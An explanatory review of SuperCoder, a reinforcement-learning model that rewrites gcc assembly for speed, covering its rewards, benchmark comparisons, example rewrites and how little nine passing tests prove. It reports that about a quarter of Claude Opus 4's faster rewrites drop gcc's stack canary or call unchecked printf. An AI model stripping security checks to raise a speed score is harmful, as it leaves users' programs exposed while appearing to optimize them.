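A SILO-style check of everything PPO scored would take nearly two weeks of processor time, or about five hours on 64 cores, assuming one candidate per program. Time is therefore a smaller obstacle to formal proof than the programs themselves.

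SILO tried a policy gradient method that had almost no successes to learn from. SuperCoder started from a model that had been trained extensively on code and whose output was correct more than half the time, so almost every batch contained correct answers to reinforce.

### Did partial credit make the model worse?

The trained model reached an average speedup of 1.46 with the main reward (1.47 in the first version of the paper) and 1.38 with the alternative reward. Changing α between 5 and 10 made little difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that optimizing the final speedup directly is more effective.

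It is hard to see how this explains the result, because both rewards depend on the final speedup. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the main reward "speedup-only" and the alternative "correctness-guided speedup", which makes them sound more different than they are. Both require a candidate to pass every test before its speed counts. If α is large, the alternative is close to the main reward multiplied by α, and multiplying every reward by the same number changes neither the ranking of candidates nor the ratios between their rewards.

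GRPO's formula makes this easy to check, since it removes differences of scale. For the five candidates from before, the advantages are:

| Candidate | Main reward | Alternative, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests, 1.6 ms | +1.24 | +1.15 |
| Copies the baseline | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Passes all tests, 2.5 ms | +0.37 | +0.44 |
| Passes 8 of 9 tests | −1.18 | −0.87 |
| Does not assemble | −1.18 | −1.47 |

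Both rewards treat the three correct programs nearly the same. The alternative reward mainly separates the two failures. PPO computes its advantages differently, but it would use the same rewards.

A narrower explanation for SuperCoder's lower result with the alternative reward may be that it gives speed somewhat less weight. With α = 5, going from code that doesn't assemble to a copy of the baseline raises the reward by 7 points, and going from the copy to a program 1.25 times as fast adds another 1.25. The second gain divided by the first is 0.18, compared with 0.25 in the main reward. Chambon and colleagues found that this kind of shift can matter. They gave wrong programs −1 and correct ones a score that depended on speed. When correct programs scored between 0 and 1, 24.3% of the model's answers were both correct and among the faster half of human solutions. When correct programs scored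 between 0.5 and 1, which leaves less of the range for speed, 21.4% were. But if this were the cause of SuperCoder's lower result, α = 10 should have recovered part of the loss, because it brings the ratio back up to 0.21.

The difference may be chance. Wei and colleagues give the main result as 1.46 ± 0.12, a 95% confidence interval over five runs, and 1.38 lies inside it. The pass rate was 95.0% in all five runs, so these were probably five evaluations of one trained model. If so, the interval leaves out the variation between training runs, and the real uncertainty is larger. Training several models with each reward would show whether the difference is due to chance.

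Partial credit should be most useful for a model that rarely writes a correct program. Jing and colleagues tested it on a 32-billion-parameter model that solved 11.1% of their programming tasks. At that rate, about four in ten groups of eight candidates would contain no correct program. Their reward for failed programs rises in small steps, from −0.05 for an answer with no usable code to 0.10 for a program that runs but prints the wrong result. Every correct program receives at least 0.15, and more if it is fast. Trained with this reward, the model solved 54.6% of the tasks, compared with 39.5% without the steps for failed programs.

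Other results in the same experiment weaken this evidence for partial credit. Removing a 0.10 bonus for matching an expert's speed, which only correct programs can earn, lowered the figure almost as much, to 39.9%. A model trained with a plain reward for passing the tests, without partial credit, reached 50.0%. Jing and colleagues trained each version with the same single random seed and caution that the comparison can't show that any one component is necessary. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance variation between runs.

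There is better evidence against rewarding incorrect programs for speed. Chambon and colleagues tried a reward that added a correctness score to a speed score, so a fast but wrong program still got some reward. With this reward, 36 to 42% of answers were correct, compared with 46 to 48% when only correct programs were rewarded. When they rewarded speed alone, the model stopped producing correct programs. Neither of SuperCoder's rewards gives an incorrect program credit for speed.

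The same experiments suggest rewarding speed in steps, which Wei and colleagues do not report trying. Both of their rewards vary continuously with the measured time, so a candidate that happens to run 2% faster gets a 2% higher reward. Chambon and colleagues got better results with a reward that rose in a few steps, and the best results with a single threshold. The share of answers that were correct and in the faster half rose from 24.3% with a continuous score to 27.5% with steps and 29.8% with a threshold. Chambon and colleagues think that steps keep some of the timing noise out of training. SuperCoder could, for example, be given the same reward for every speedup between 1.2 and 1.5. The result may not carry over, because the models Chambon and colleagues trained wrote whole programs from a problem description and could gain speed by choosing a better algorithm.

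### Imitation instead of reward

Wei and colleagues also trained a version by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Nobody has a collection of ideal assembly for these programs, so the researchers had the starting model write eight candidates for each program and kept the fastest one that passed the tests. They then trained the model to imitate these answers with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This resembles a single round of SILO's training, which also had the network imitate its own best rewrites.

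The imitation model passed the tests on 92.5% of programs, with an average speedup of 1.39 ± 0.05. PPO's pass rate was 2.5 percentage points higher (five programs out of 200), and the confidence intervals for speed overlap. Wei and colleagues believe reinforcement learning suits the task better because it rewards speed directly and doesn't tie the model to existing examples. The comparison only modestly supports that view, and the two versions also differed in more than the training signal. The imitation model used LoRA, and its examples had to be chosen from about 63,000 candidates, eight times as many as PPO scored.

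Imitation is limited by its examples, which are only as good as the best of eight attempts by the starting model. On the evaluation programs, the best of eight was about as fast as SuperCoder's first attempt, so a model that copied such examples perfectly would produce code of roughly that speed. Further rounds could raise the limit, because the improved model would write better examples for the next round. PPO does something similar continuously, since the most recently updated model generates each batch of candidates.

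## What pass rates and speedups were reported?

PPO, GRPO and imitation produced models of about the same quality. All three models write correct assembly far more often than any model not trained for the task. Their lead in the speed of the assembly is smaller, and SuperCoder's lead over Claude Opus 4, which wrote the fastest assembly of the models not trained for the task, is within the margin of error.

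Wei and colleagues gave 23 untrained models and their own trained ones the same 200 evaluation programs. They timed the results with a benchmarking tool called hyperfine, discarding the first three runs and averaging the next ten. These are their figures from January 2026 for the main models, with failed or slower candidates counted as a speedup of 1:

| Model | Passes all tests | Assembles | Average speedup | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
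|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (starting model) | 61.4% | 77.9% | 1.10 ± 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SuperCoder, PPO | 95.0% | 96.0% | 1.46 ± 0.12 | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.64 |
| SuperCoder, GRPO | 94.7% | 95.0% | 1.44 ± 0.07 | – | – | – |
| SuperCoder, imitation | 92.5% | 95.5% | 1.39 ± 0.05 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 90.0% | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.03 |
| llm-compiler-13b | 59.5% | 60.5% | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.63 |
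| GPT-5 | 6.0% | 78.5% | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

About three quarters of SuperCoder's programs ran at least 1.17 times as fast as gcc's, which is its 25th-percentile speedup. It therefore does more than copy the baselines, which would give a pass rate of 100% but no speedup. Every untrained model failed on more than a quarter of the programs, so none could score above 1.00 at the 25th percentile.

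### Where the untrained models fail

For most general-purpose models, getting code to assemble was easier than getting it to pass the tests. GPT-5 wrote 157 programs that assembled, and 12 of them passed. SuperCoder wrote 192 that assembled, and 190 of them passed.

Wei and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with similar rates (81.0% assembled, 5.0% passed). It often left out the code that sets up the stack canary, or called `scanf`, the C function that reads input, without first setting up the arguments. It also changed the calculation in some programs and mismanaged the stack in others. The researchers concluded that it gave up correctness in pursuit of optimization.

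DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in text before it answers, scored zero for a different reason. It reached its output limit while still discussing instructions and possible optimizations, before it wrote the assembly program. Its score is therefore weak evidence about whether it can write assembly.

llm-compiler-13b comes from a family of models that Meta trained on assembly and on compilers' internal code. It produced usable assembly less often than GPT-5, but nearly all of what assembled also passed. Two sibling models with further training passed only 2% of the time, probably because that training was for other jobs, such as translating assembly back into a compiler's internal form.

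### Is SuperCoder faster than Claude Opus 4?

Claude Opus 4 failed on almost half the programs but had a higher median speedup than SuperCoder. Its average speedup on the 103 programs it got right works out to about 1.83, compared with 1.48 on the 190 SuperCoder got right. These are different sets of programs, and Claude Opus 4 may have failed on the ones that were harder to speed up. But SuperCoder's overall average seems to come more from being correct nearly every time than from finding bigger improvements.

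The overall averages, 1.46 and 1.43, are too close to rank the two models. SuperCoder's confidence interval runs from 1.34 to 1.58.

Claude Opus 4's speedups on correct programs are also oddly uniform. Only 51.5% of programs pass, so for the median to reach 1.58, nearly every correct program must have a speedup of about 1.58 or more. Given the overall average, the fastest quarter can then average only about 2.1. One would expect speedups to differ more across a varied set of programs, so some of the gain may come from a change that most of the rewrites share.

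GPT-5's average speedup of 1.13 comes from 12 correct programs, which must have run about 3.2 times as fast as their baselines on average. Twelve programs are too few to say much about how fast its code is in general.

### What changed between the two versions of the paper

In May 2025, Wei and colleagues reported that SuperCoder, then called Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-PPO, had a pass rate of 96.0% and an average speedup of 1.47x. It came first on every measure in a comparison with 20 other models. The strongest general-purpose competitor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass rate of 58.5% and an average speedup of 1.22x.

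By January 2026 the researchers had added GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to the comparison. SuperCoder kept the highest pass rate and the highest average speedup, but Claude Opus 4 had a higher median and 75th percentile. The researchers also averaged SuperCoder's results over five runs, which may be why its main figures changed slightly, and added GRPO, imitation and most of the experiments described below. The abstract by Wei and colleagues on the website of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has the May figures.

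### More attempts per program

SuperCoder's average speedup rises from 1.46 to 1.93 if it writes eight candidates for each program and the user keeps the fastest one that passes. So the model can often write a considerably faster version than its first, though not reliably, and more training might help.

Some of the increase must be luck, because picking the fastest of eight also picks out favorable timings. This effect is probably small. If each timing had a random error of 2%, choosing the best of eight equally fast programs would add only about 3%. A bigger drawback is that the user needs a set of tests and has to run all eight candidates. Each extra candidate also increases the chance that a wrong program passes those tests.

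Wei and colleagues also tried iterative refinement, in which the model is told whether its candidate failed to assemble, failed a test or ran slowly, and then tries again. Claude Opus 4, SuperCoder and the starting model all improved with more rounds, and SuperCoder improved the most. This is a little surprising, because SuperCoder was trained only on single attempts with no feedback in the prompt.

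### Changing the prompt

Adding worked examples to the prompt often helps language models with unfamiliar tasks. Here it mostly did harm. Each cell gives the pass rate and the average speedup:

| Model | No examples | 2 examples | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder, PPO | 95.0%, 1.46 | 90.5%, 1.59 | 81.0%, 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5%, 1.43 | 15.0%, 1.13 | 12.5%, 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4%, 1.10 | 35.0%, 1.10 | 30.5%, 1.06 |

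Wei and colleagues cite earlier work on code optimization in which examples biased the model and led it to misunderstand the task. That could explain Claude Opus 4's sharp drop in correctness, since its code assembled slightly more often with examples (95.0%) but rarely produced the right output.

The other two models may have optimized more aggressively when given examples. With two examples, the starting model passed far fewer tests but its average speedup stayed the same, so the programs it got right must have improved more. SuperCoder also had more failures and larger gains. If failures count as 0, as they did in training, its average speedup is at most about 1.50 with two examples, up from 1.41 with none, which would make two examples the better prompt by the training reward as well. However, the difference is small compared with the variation between runs, and the average drops to 1.35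 with four examples.

Wei and colleagues also used a program called GEPA to rewrite the instructions for GPT-4o. GEPA tests prompts, has a second model (here GPT-5) explain what went wrong, and revises the prompts. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 5.0% to 7.5%, but its speedup hardly changed. They suspect that assembly optimization takes more specialist knowledge than a better prompt can supply.

### Programs chosen at random

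The main evaluation uses programs that gcc itself sped up a great deal, which could have favored SuperCoder, since its training programs came from the same selection. Wei and colleagues therefore drew another 200 programs from CodeNet at random, none of them in the training or evaluation sets:

| Model | Passes, main set | Passes, random set | Speedup, main set | Speedup, random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
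| SuperCoder, PPO | 95.0% | 93.5% | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 43.0% | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4% | 40.0% | 1.10 | 1.07 |

SuperCoder's pass rate fell by three programs out of 200, while the starting model's fell by about 43. This is the paper's best evidence that SuperCoder learned something in training that carries over to other contest programs.

The speedups are harder to understand. A random sample should contain more short-running programs, which better assembly can do little to speed up. As expected, Claude Opus 4's speedup over the baseline on correct programs fell, from 1.83 to about 1.23 times. But SuperCoder's rose from 1.48 to 1.61. The rise might be due to chance, because 1.57 is just inside the confidence interval for the main set. Or SuperCoder may have learned some change that speeds up even very short programs. The researchers describe their conclusions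 as largely unchanged and don't discuss the rise.

### Without gcc's assembly

When the prompt contained only the C source, none of SuperCoder's answers assembled. Wei and colleagues saw similar drops for llm-compiler-13b and the Claude models, and concluded that current language models can build on a compiler's output but can't replace the compiler.

SuperCoder therefore learned to edit existing assembly. A 130-line baseline already contains the text constants, library calls, stack setup and assembler directives, so SuperCoder can copy these and concentrate on the parts that affect speed. Training never rewarded it for producing them from scratch, because every prompt included a working version.

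The score of zero probably understates SuperCoder's ability to write assembly. The prompt without a baseline differs from every prompt used in training, and the experiment with worked examples shows that such changes affect the model's performance. It is also unclear whether training caused the failure, because the researchers give no result for the starting model on the same test. A fairer test would be to train a model on C-only prompts and measure its performance.

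Other work suggests that the setup matters a lot. *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025) had models write assembly from a compiler's intermediate code, a form between the source language and assembly. DeepSeek-R1, which scored zero in the SuperCoder evaluation when given gcc's finished assembly, produced 16 correct programs in this setup, using an automatically improved prompt and two rounds of optimization after its first attempt. The researchers compared the speed of these programs with the output of clang, another widely used C compiler, at its -O3 setting. In one case, the model beat clang by using vector instructions, which process several values at once.

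Needing a baseline is a minor drawback for someone who wants faster programs, because gcc is free and compiles a contest program in a fraction of a second.

### Later results on the benchmark

The untrained models in the SuperCoder paper date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do much better. *InCoder-32B* (2026) introduced a 32-billion-parameter model for industrial programming and tested it on Wei and colleagues' benchmark, along with 16 other models. A few weeks later, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InCoder-32B-Thinking*, added a version that reasons in text before it answers. Both papers use the name SuperCoder for the benchmark, and neither includes the SuperCoder model in its results. Some of the scores were:

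| Model | Passes | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|
| InCoder-32B-Thinking | 93.0% | 3.93 |
| InCoder-32B | 91.0% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 64.0% | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | 54.0% | 1.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.0% | 8.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4 passed 37.0% of the programs in Wei and colleagues' evaluation. If the two evaluations are comparable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed most of the gap to SuperCoder without SuperCoder's training. Yang and colleagues write that their model surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this benchmark, but it does so only in pass rate, not in speedup.

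These speedups should not be compared with SuperCoder's 1.46, which counts failures as 1, because they probably average over correct programs only. GLM-4.7 passed on only one program in five, so if its failures counted as 1, its correct programs would have to run 39 times as fast as gcc's on average to give its overall figure of 8.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 4.6 is therefore probably better compared with SuperCoder's 1.48 or Claude Opus 4's 1.83, which cover correct programs only. The gap would still be large, but differences in hardware, compiler settings or timing could account for some of it.

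The samples may also have been small. All 16 comparison models have pass rates that are even whole percentages, which would be very unlikely with 200 programs and suggests that the researchers used 50. GLM-4.7's average would then come from ten programs, and one or two extreme cases could produce most of it.

In its error analysis, *InCoder-32B* reports that 83% of the model's failures on the benchmark were unmodified copies of gcc's assembly. A copy should pass every test, so "failure" here probably includes correct code that is no faster than gcc's. If so, the analysis doesn't explain why 9% of the programs failed tests.

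The reasoning version's much higher speedup, 3.93 compared with 1.3, suggests that thinking before writing code, which SuperCoder's prompt doesn't allow, may help. But Yang and colleagues also trained that version on more than twice as much specialized data, much of it showing how a model corrected its code after an error, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference.

### Has anyone replicated SuperCoder?

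No one appears to have independently replicated SuperCoder's training, and its weights and code don't appear to be public. Wei and colleagues link to neither in the paper. The InCoder researchers must have obtained or rebuilt the benchmark programs, but their results don't show whether the training works.

Other researchers have discussed the method without repeating it. Chambon and colleagues include SuperCoder in a table of related work and classify its reward, but their own experiments are on a different task. *RL-Based ARM Compiler Optimization* (kaori02, 2026), posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposes using SuperCoder as the main recipe for a model intended to beat gcc -O3 on ARM processors, the kind in most phones. This would test the method on another instruction set.

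It shouldn't be very expensive for another group to test whether the recipe gives similar gains, because the starting model and CodeNet are public, the paper lists the main training settings, and the original run needed only four GPUs. To check the exact figures, the group would also need the list of programs, the gcc version and the processor that Wei and colleagues used.

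## What do the faster programs do differently from the compiler's?

Wei and colleagues analyzed Claude Opus 4's rewrites rather than SuperCoder's, keeping the fastest correct one of eight attempts at each program. Most of the rewrites reorganize loops, and about a quarter leave out gcc's stack canary. They counted how often each kind of change occurs, but did not measure how much time it saves.

### Nine kinds of change

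Wei and colleagues compared each rewrite with gcc's assembly and sorted the differences into nine kinds:

| Kind of change | What it covers | Share of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Loop restructuring | Reordering a loop, changing its branches, or unrolling it so that one pass does the work of several | 68.2% |
| Arithmetic | Cheaper operations, such as a shift in place of a division | 45.0% |
| Address calculation | Fewer steps to work out where a value is in memory | 30.5% |
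| Stack canary removal | No check for buffer overflows | about 25% |
| Algorithmic simplification | A simpler method, or a library function such as `strcmp` in place of custom code | about 25% |
| Register allocation | A different choice of which values to keep in which registers | – |
| Function calls | A plain library function in place of a checked or heavier one | – |
| Instruction selection | One specialized instruction in place of several general ones | – |
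| Branch elimination | An instruction that picks between two values, in place of a jump | – |

The last four kinds seem to be rarer. One rewrite can contain several kinds of change. The shares of the first five kinds add up to nearly 200%, so the average rewrite has about two of them.

Wei describes the percentages in the thesis as shares of the rewrites that passed every test. They can't be shares of all 200 evaluation programs, because 136 programs would be 68.0% and 137 would be 68.5%. Claude Opus 4 passed on 103 programs with a single attempt, and 151 is the only total between 103 and 200 that fits all three exact percentages. With eight attempts, it therefore probably produced 151 correct rewrites, of which 103 restructured a loop.

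A change that is common in the faster programs does not necessarily make them faster. Picking the fastest of eight attempts selects whole programs, so a program with one valuable change can also contain others that do nothing or even slow it down. Wei writes that the changes in a program depend on one another, which makes it hard to automatically isolate the ones that produced the speedup, and calls this an open problem.

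SuperCoder's mix of changes could also be quite different, because its training reinforced whatever made programs measurably faster.

### A loop replaced by one instruction

The first of two published examples counts the 1 bits in a number, and the rewrite replaces gcc's loop with the `popcnt` instruction. For the number 5, gcc's version runs 19 instructions and the rewrite runs two, `popcnt` and the return. The rewrite doesn't need gcc's separate test for zero, because `popcnt` gives 0 for an input of 0.

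SuperCoder did not write this code. Wei and colleagues credited it to models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first version of their paper, and to Claude Opus 4 in the second.

The usual default target, which excludes `popcnt`, is only one reason why gcc -O3 keeps the loop. gcc also seems to have had no rule for this particular loop. A gcc developer, acoplan (2021), in *Missed popcount recognition*, reported that gcc recognized one way of counting bits but not another. The loop it recognized repeats this step until b is zero:

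```c
b &= b - 1;
```

Each step removes the lowest 1 from b. For example, binary 1100 becomes 1000 and then 0000, so the number of steps is the number of 1s. Godbolt (2025) shows in *Pop goes the...population count?* that gcc replaces such a loop with a single `popcnt` when set to target an Intel processor from 2010. But another developer replied to acoplan that gcc also failed to recognize a loop that shifts x and adds `x & 1`, which is how the paper's function works. The request was still open in October 2022, so gcc versions of that time would probably not have used `popcnt` for the paper's function even when set to target a newer processor.

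Compiler developers can add the missing rule. *Recognize naive popcount loop pattern* (Gorakh, 2025) proposes one for LLVM, the framework behind the clang compiler. It covers a similar loop that always checks all 64 bits, for which LLVM had been generating about 57 instructions on some processors. Wei describes both published examples as beyond the reach of a state-of-the-art compiler. That is too strong for the popcount example, since gcc makes the same replacement when the programmer writes the loop differently.

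Levine (2025) called the example "contrived" in *Paper*, a post to the newsgroup comp.compilers, and said the whole method looked like "asking for trouble". There is good evidence that the example is contrived. The tutorial for *STOKE*, the random-search superoptimizer, uses the same loop, and the gcc assembly in the tutorial matches the gcc assembly in the paper instruction for instruction, apart from padding and label names. Alex Aiken worked on both projects.

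The bit counter probably comes from that tutorial and not from the 200 evaluation programs, because it is a single function and they are complete programs. Its listing also has `retq` and `$0x1`, as in the tutorial, where STOKE extracted the code from a finished binary. The paper's other example has `ret` and `$1`, the way gcc normally writes assembly.

In the tutorial, random search starts from an empty program and finds the `popcnt` version, which cuts the time for 100 million calls from 1.046 to 0.133 seconds. According to the tutorial, the example is so simple that STOKE is almost guaranteed to find the best answer, but some of the test numbers must be longer than 32 bits. Otherwise STOKE sometimes returns a 32-bit form of `popcnt`, which ignores the upper half of the register.

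The example shows that a general-purpose model can identify what a loop computes and replace it with the equivalent instruction. But the tutorial is public, so this exact replacement may have been in the model's training data. The example is weak evidence about why contest programs got faster.

### A search for the largest divisor

The second example comes from a complete program. It takes a number n and a starting value d, and looks for the largest divisor of n that is no greater than d. It tries d, then d − 1, and so on, and prints the first one that divides n without a remainder. This is gcc's version of the search, with new labels and added comments:

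```
        testl %eax, %eax    # is d above zero?
        jle   .DONE         # if not, there is nothing to try
        movl  %eax, %r8d    # keep d in %r8d
        jmp   .TRY          # start with the first division
.NEXT:  subl  $1, %r8d      # d = d - 1
        je    .DONE         # stop if d is now zero
.TRY:   movl  %ecx, %eax    # put n where the division needs it
        cltd                # extend n to 64 bits
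        idivl %r8d          # divide by d, remainder in %edx
        testl %edx, %edx    # is the remainder zero?
        jne   .NEXT         # if not, try the next d
```

If d fails to divide n, the processor runs the five instructions from `.TRY` and then the two from `.NEXT`, or seven in all. Claude Opus 4 wrote this instead:

```
        testl %eax, %eax    # is d above zero?
        jle   .DONE         # if not, there is nothing to try
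.TRY:   movl  %ecx, %edx    # copy n
        movl  %eax, %esi    # copy d
        movl  %edx, %eax    # put n where the division needs it
        cltd                # extend n to 64 bits
        idivl %esi          # divide by d, remainder in %edx
        testl %edx, %edx    # is the remainder zero?
        je    .FOUND        # if so, go and print d
        decl  %esi          # d = d - 1
        movl  %esi, %eax    # copy d back
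        jg    .TRY          # go on while d is above zero
```

Here a failed division takes ten instructions. The three extra ones only move values between registers. The code copies n to %edx and then to %eax, although it could copy n straight to %eax, and it copies d back and forth between %eax and %esi on every pass. Moving d to %esi once, before the loop, would bring the count back to seven.

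Wei and colleagues present this as a simpler loop that removes gcc's initial jump and some padding. The padding places the loop at an address that suits the processor. The jump skips over the padding, so removing the padding saves space but no time. Removing the jump saves little time because it runs only once.

The model's version does save a few instructions outside the loop. With k failed divisions before a successful one, the instructions from the first test to the end of the program, leaving out those inside the printing function, come to

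- 20 + 7k for gcc,
- 15 + 10k for Claude Opus 4.

The model's version runs fewer instructions than gcc's when k, the number of times the search fails, is 0 or 1, and more when k is larger. For n = 35 and a starting value of 17, the search fails ten times before it reaches 7, so gcc's code runs 90 instructions and the model's runs 115.

The two loops probably take about the same time, even though one has more instructions. Both perform one division per attempt, and division is one of the slowest operations on whole numbers. A modern processor can run the extra register moves while a division is under way. There is no obvious reason why the model's loop would be faster.

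The remaining differences come after the loop. gcc's code calls `__printf_chk`, a version of `printf` with security checks, and passes it an extra argument. The model's code calls plain `printf`, which takes the number to print from %esi. The loop already keeps d there, so the code doesn't need to copy it, which saves only one instruction per run.

The model also removed the canary check at the end. The check's three instructions run once and take about a nanosecond, while starting a program on Linux takes hundreds of microseconds. Removing the check could matter in a small function that a program calls millions of times, but not here. Wei and colleagues give no timing for this example, and there is no reason in the listing to expect a large speedup.

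Claude Opus 4 kept the slow method of searching down from the starting value, though a much faster one was probably available. If the starting value is half of n, the answer is n divided by its smallest divisor above 1, and a search for that divisor can stop at the square root of n. For the prime number 1,000,003, that search takes about 1,000 divisions, compared with about 500,000 when searching down from half.

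### Which of these changes could a compiler make?

Optimizing compilers routinely change loops, arithmetic, addresses, registers and branches, so most of the nine kinds include changes that gcc could make but doesn't. Often gcc has the rule but wrongly estimates whether to apply it. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in clang. A contest program multiplied a number by 7. A processor can get the same result by shifting the number left three bits, which multiplies it by 8, and then subtracting the original number. Clang's optimizer, LLVM, has a rule for this replacement but estimated that the multiplication would be faster. A language model made the replacement, and the program's speedup over clang -O3 rose from 1.06 to 1.16.

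A method that times its candidates can correct such misjudgments without understanding the processor. Best-of-8 sampling and SuperCoder's training both work this way.

Other changes, such as using `popcnt`, need the user's permission. Wei and colleagues also list the specialized instructions `bsrq`, which finds the highest 1 bit in a number, and `cmov`, which copies a value only if a condition holds. These two don't need permission because every x86-64 processor has them.

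Removing the canary or calling `printf` without its checks gives up protection against some memory errors. A user can allow this with compiler options, so a gain from these changes doesn't reflect better optimization. About a quarter of the correct rewrites removed the canary, or nearly 40 programs if the total was 151. Some function swaps are harmless but should save very little time. For example, Wei and colleagues mention `scanf` in place of `__isoc99_scanf`. In the GNU C library, these two functions share nearly all their code and differ mainly in how they treat one rarely used format code.

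Algorithmic simplification often requires knowing what a program is for. Suppose a program converts text to a number with its own loop:

```c
while (*s) n = 10 * n + (*s++ - '0');
```

A model might replace this loop with the library function `atoi`. Both turn "42" into 42. But for "-5", `atoi` returns −5 and the loop returns −25, because the character code for the minus sign is three below the code for 0. The replacement is safe if the contest problem guarantees that all inputs are positive. gcc doesn't have access to the problem, so it has to preserve the −25. The model's prompt doesn't include the problem either, so any assumption that the inputs are positive has to come from the C code.

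In other cases the code itself contains all the information needed to optimize it, but a compiler has no rule that covers so large a pattern. Mikek and colleagues describe a program that counts the 1s in the binary forms of all the numbers from 1 to k. The C code loops over the numbers and, for each number, loops over its bits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced both loops with a single loop over bit positions, which calculates how many of the numbers have a 1 in each position. For k = 5, the last bit is 1 in three numbers (1, 3 and 5), the middle bit in two (2 and 3) and the first bit in two (4 and 5), for a total of 7. For k = 1,000,000, the original makes about 19 million passes through its inner loop, while the new version makes about 20 passes in all.

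In the same researchers' most extreme case, a program that looks for a path through a grid ran 1,384 times as fast after the rewrite, averaged over ten inputs. Among other changes, the new version requested memory for the whole grid at once instead of separately for each row. This change required recognizing that the program never needs to handle the rows as separate blocks.

These larger changes seem to be easier to make in C than in assembly. Mikek and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same budget of attempts at each level and measured the speed of 100 CodeNet programs against clang -O3:

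| What the model could rewrite | Average speedup | Median | 75th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C source only | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 2.98 |
| Assembly only | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| C, assembly and the compiler's intermediate code | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 16.97 |

In the runs that combined all levels, 85% of the batches of C rewrites contained at least one correct program, compared with 57% of the batches of assembly rewrites. Rewriting in C also leaves registers and the stack to the compiler, which can optimize the new code further.

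The result for assembly is far below what Wei and colleagues measured for the same model, an average speedup of 1.22 and a 75th percentile of 1.45 from a single attempt. The averages are not directly comparable, because the two groups used different compilers, processors and programs, and Mikek and colleagues calculated a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values. Mikek and colleagues also timed programs on inputs of widely varying size, including very large ones, where a better loop should save the most time. If better loops were the main source of the gains over gcc, a model would probably find more than 3% here too. The gap suggests that some of the gain over gcc depends on the particular baseline or on how the researchers timed the programs.

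## How much does passing nine tests prove?

Passing nine tests makes it unlikely that a program is wrong on most inputs, but it is weak evidence against errors that affect only a few. Wei and colleagues used an average of 8.9 tests per evaluation program.

### Nine passes and no failures

Suppose a candidate gives the wrong output on a share q of all inputs, and each test input is an independent random draw. The chance that the candidate passes n tests is then

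(1 − q)^n.

A candidate that is wrong on half of all inputs has a 1 in 512 chance of passing nine tests. One that is wrong on 10% of inputs passes 39% of the time, and one that is wrong on 1% passes 91% of the time.

To see how large q could still be after n passes, set this chance to 5% and solve for q:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Passing nine tests gives a 95% upper bound of 28% on the share of inputs the candidate gets wrong. If it were wrong on more than 28% of inputs, it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all nine. The bound is not an estimate, and the true share may well be zero.

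| Passes without a failure | Upper bound on the share of failing inputs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The formula assumes the candidate was fixed before the tests were run. Best-of-8 sampling breaks this assumption because the candidate is chosen partly by its test results. If eight candidates each give wrong output on 10% of inputs, independently of one another, there is a 98% chance that at least one passes all nine tests. The user then keeps the fastest candidate that passed, which may be fast because it is wrong.

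### Contest inputs are not random draws

The 28% figure also depends on what "all inputs" means. For the bit counter, it could mean all 2^64 numbers or only the numbers whose bits a particular program needs to count. The three-term version is wrong on nearly all of the 2^64 numbers but might be right on every number that program uses.

Good contest tests are more demanding than random ones, so passing nine of them could be much stronger evidence that a program is correct than passing nine random tests. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a system in which language models write contest problems and tests. The tests include every small input, large random inputs, inputs that defeat common wrong methods, and inputs that make inefficient programs run out of time. An empty list might come up once in a million random draws, but a careful problem setter includes it on purpose.

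Problem setters design tests to catch contestants' mistakes, such as choosing a method that works only in simple cases. Assembly rewrites can fail in other ways, for example by using a register too narrow for a large total. Also, people probably didn't design most of SuperCoder's test inputs.

### Where the inputs came from

Wei and colleagues took their inputs from the AlphaCode project. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models to solve contest problems and released the CodeContests dataset, which includes problems from CodeNet. They made new test inputs for the dataset from existing ones by flipping bits, randomly raising or lowering whole numbers, and swapping or changing characters in text. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all printed the same output for it.

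Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to write test inputs from a problem's description. Wei and colleagues don't specify which kind of input they used. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) combined CodeNet programs with AlphaCode inputs in the same way, and they say a language model generated the inputs.

Both methods tend to miss large inputs. Changing a number in a small example usually gives another small example, and a language model can't easily write out a list of 100,000 numbers. Li and colleagues checked 50 accepted programs by hand and found that 4% were wrong and 42% were correct but too slow for the contest. Larger inputs would have exposed many of the slow ones.

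Some inputs also break the rules of the problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling from language models, gives an example where a mutated input is zero but the problem requires a positive number. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a program for each problem to check whether inputs are valid. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated inputs in CodeContests passed.

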